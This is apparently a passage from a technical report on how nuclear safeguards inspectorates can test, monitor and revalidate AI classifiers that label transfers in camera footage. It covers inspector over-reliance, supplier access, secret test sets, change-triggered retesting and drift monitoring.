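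The teams were much less discerning when one AI agreed with their mistake, rejecting correct advice 64.5% of the time. An inspectorate that runs two models should therefore be careful about how it presents them. Two models catch more if either one can flag an event, but if the second model shares the inspector's error, the inspector may be more likely to stick with it.

General warnings seem to help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduce the bias people pick up from a faulty AI, which fits Sandia's result for general warnings. Changing the order of work looks more promising. In the study of 122 questions, people who answered smaller component questions without seeing the AI's answer did not show the same over-reliance. At the pond, an inspector could note what moved and in which direction before seeing the model's label.

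*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the person's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Suppose an inspector judges 200 events and is right about 180. After seeing the model's labels, the inspector corrects 12 mistakes but changes five right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93.5%, and the inspectorate can find the five errors that the model introduced only if it has the full record. If all five were casks that the inspector reclassified as tool crates, the inspectorate would have to change the procedure despite the higher accuracy.

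### What each level of access permits

Inspectors also need material from the supplier, and the more they get, the more they can check. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| Access | Checks it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Labels only, such as "cask" | Tests on known events; coarse known-answer tests |
| Exact scores | Sensitive known-answer tests; masking methods such as SHAP; monitoring of scores over time |
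| The model's weights | File hashes; designed fingerprints; probes; formal verification |
| Training data and labels | Searches for wrong labels, shortcuts and overlap with the test images |
| Training code and development records | Repeating the training; counting the versions the developer tried |

Inspectors can find a shortcut in the training data before anyone runs the model. An inspector who sorts the 200 training transfers by lighting will notice that the lamp was on in every one. Development records show whether the developer tried only one version or tried 20 and chose the one that happened to get a clean test result.

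The weights, which suppliers tend to guard most closely, aren't always the most useful thing to have. The most successful tool in the *AuditBench* experiments did not use them, and Smith and colleagues rated data and source code highest. An inspectorate worried about shortcuts might do better to negotiate for the data first. If it is worried about tampering, it needs the files, or at least hashes calculated on a computer it trusts.

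Inspectors can also have less access to a model than it seems. Anderson and colleagues note that users may reach some models only through a programming interface and then have to assess them from outside. The model then runs on the supplier's computer, so the supplier can replace it between tests and receives a copy of every test image.

### Secret tests and confidential plants

The inspectorate keeps its test images and threshold secret, so the operator has to answer questions raised by a system whose tests it cannot examine. The operator and the supplier also keep secrets, including the plant's layout and the model's weights, and each one rules out a check that would otherwise be possible.

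Murphy and Barr, in *Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards*, describe a 2022 workshop at which 15 specialists discussed an imaginary system that would search satellite video, social media and public records for signs of diversion. The certification criteria they worked from list the protection of trade secrets as one of the obstacles to transparency. Participants thought that the IAEA would want to monitor the system to know how it behaves, and that states would want it monitored to be sure nobody was misusing it or their data. All the participants came from the US Department of Energy's side, so they were guessing at other states' views.

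The inspectorate can avoid some of the conflict by running the supplier's model on its own isolated computer. The supplier then never sees the test images, and the inspectorate can test the model without reading its weights. The inspectorate can then report only totals, such as two misses in 59. A state that learned both misses happened at night would know when to move a cask, so only the people repairing the model should receive that detail.

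Before the test, the inspectorate can give the operator a hash of the complete test set, including the expected answers and a long random number that prevents anyone from guessing the contents from the hash. If a dispute arises, a neutral expert can examine the set and recalculate the hash to confirm that the inspectorate didn't change the test afterwards. The expert still has to judge whether the test was reasonable.

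Synthetic data let people build and compare methods without seeing any plant's records. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) says the IAEA uses machine learning to generate synthetic accounting and verification data for outside researchers. A model that does well on such data still needs to be tested on real records.

There is also a good case for the inspectorate, operator and supplier developing systems together. The operator knows which containers will arrive next year, when the crane is due for maintenance and who switches on the lamp. If it is involved early, it can provide the inspectorate with correctly labelled footage and staged transfers, and have a say in how it will receive and answer alarms. The supplier learns at the start that inspectors will need exact scores and a copy of the files, while these are still easy to provide.

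A state that helps develop the tool could learn enough to evade it. The parties can reduce this risk by designing the tool together but having the inspectorate alone do the final training, set the threshold and choose the final test images. Euratom's arrangement already resembles this, because the Joint Research Centre built the tool and inspectors train the classifiers.

### When earlier evidence expires

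A test result describes one model at one threshold on one kind of footage. When any of these changes, only some of the evidence remains valid. The schedule below is a proposal based on what each check depends on, not an inspectorate's rule.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Check before relying on the system again |
|---|---|---|
| New software library or processor | Whether scores are still the same | New hashes; comparison with the old baseline |
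| Retraining | Every result for the old model | Known events kept out of training; new hashes and baseline |
| New threshold | Both error rates | Recount from the stored scores of earlier tests |
| Moved camera, new lens or new lamps | Accuracy in this view | Staged transfer; manual review alongside the model |
| New container or handling procedure | Detection of that kind of transfer | Staged examples; manual review until the model passes |
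| Broken seal or gap in custody | Whether anyone altered the equipment | Hashes read on a trusted computer; full baseline comparison |
| Leaked threshold or test images | Secrecy of the tests | New test images; new threshold |
| No known change | Gradual drift | Monthly known-answer test; yearly manual review of one whole period |

Repeated checks take little work when the scores stay the same. If a software update leaves every baseline score within the tolerance, the three years of transfers behind the old accuracy figure still count as evidence. A new threshold also takes little work to check if testers stored the scores and not only the labels, because they can count how many of the 59 casks scored above the new value without running anything. But if they choose the threshold because it gives the best count on those 59, the same casks can no longer test it independently, and testers need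 new events to confirm it.

Moving a camera is expensive because the archive then shows the wrong view. An ultrasound experiment described in the thyroid review illustrates how much the view can matter. Twenty operators scanned the same five patients with the same AI tool, and its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. With five patients, that is the difference between two right answers and five, so the exact range means little, but differences between patients can't explain the variation.

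After such a change, an inspectorate cannot wait three years for another 59 transfers. It could review everything by hand for six months, which might cover ten transfers at a busy pond. Ten transfers without a miss are only enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below 26%. The inspectorate would then have to accept weaker evidence for a while, stage more transfers, or keep reviewing by hand. It should choose before the camera moves, because afterwards it will have a backlog of footage and be strongly tempted to trust the model.

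Most of the schedule also depends on the inspectorate learning about the change. An operator can agree to report new lamps and containers, but a state would be very unlikely to report a change it made to stop the model from detecting a violation.

### Monitoring drift without correct labels

Some labels arrive only when an operator later declares a transfer. Inspectors can then check whether the model flagged it at the time, so every declared transfer also tests the model. If dirt on the lens raises the miss rate to 20%, the formula for known events gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss in 14 transfers. At 20 transfers a year, that takes more than eight months, plus any delay in the declarations.

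Inspectors may never learn the correct label for an undeclared transfer, but they can still watch quantities that need no labels, such as the brightness of the images, the spread of the scores and the number of alarms. A fall in false alarms deserves as much attention as a rise, because it may mean the camera has gone out of focus. If a model normally raises ten false alarms a month and they occur independently, the chance of three or fewer in a month is about 1%. In practice, false alarms come in clusters, for example during a day of maintenance, so the inspectorate should set its limits from past records instead of this calculation.

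Monitoring should compare the present with a fixed reference period, not with the previous month. If somebody dims a lamp by 2% each month, no month looks different from the one before, but after three years the lamp gives less than half its original light (0.98^36 = 0.48).

Anderson and colleagues suggest that explanations can also help show whether new data still resemble the training data, because something may have changed if a model starts to rely on unexpected features. But they give an example of how explanations can mislead. Experts expected a good model to respond to vertical stripes in a certain kind of spectrogram, and explanations sometimes showed one model doing this, even though it had been trained on everyday photographs and was classifying the spectrograms as "curtains".

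These signals show when the inspectorate should collect new evidence, but they don't measure missed detections. The inspectorate needs to decide in advance who will collect that evidence and who will review the footage by hand in the meantime.

### What current guidance asks for

The most detailed checklists are those by Baweja and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They concern nuclear security, in particular theft or sabotage by a facility's own staff, but one of them covers systems that look for anomalies in nuclear material accounts, which is close to safeguards work. It asks an organisation to:

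- assign responsibility for investigating alerts and document each investigation;
- take normal variations in the plant's operation into account before treating an alert as suspicious;
- restrict access to the system, and have people regularly review the logs of who used it;
- show which patterns in the data triggered an alert;
- keep traditional accounting methods running alongside the system, because people may rely on it too much;
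- test the system regularly on realistic diversions that vary in method, quantity and duration.

The last two requirements address missed detections. Traditional accounting can catch a loss that the model missed, and varied scenarios cover both slow and sudden theft. According to the report, there are so few real insider cases that developers must use substitute measures of performance, which may prove unreliable in practice.

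The checklist does not specify how many scenarios a test needs, what miss rate is acceptable, what "regularly" means or which changes should trigger a new test. Its section on accounting systems ends with three takeaways that repeat word for word those for door-access and patrol systems, including one about backup authentication methods. Baweja and colleagues describe their framework as a foundation for an organisation's own risk assessment and expect it to become outdated quickly.

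A facility guarding against a dishonest employee can trust its own management to run the tests and read the logs. In safeguards, the management or the state behind it may be diverting the material, so the inspectorate has to run the tests itself and keep the logs where the operator cannot edit them.

Guidance aimed at the IAEA is more general. Participants in Murphy and Barr's workshop recommended that a person periodically check a system for bias. They also recommended that the agency define clearly what each system is for, partly because its high staff turnover makes undocumented knowledge easy to lose. The IAEA's 2025 workshop called for quality controls throughout a system's life. Neither workshop specified how often to do these checks or what result would require the agency to switch a system off.
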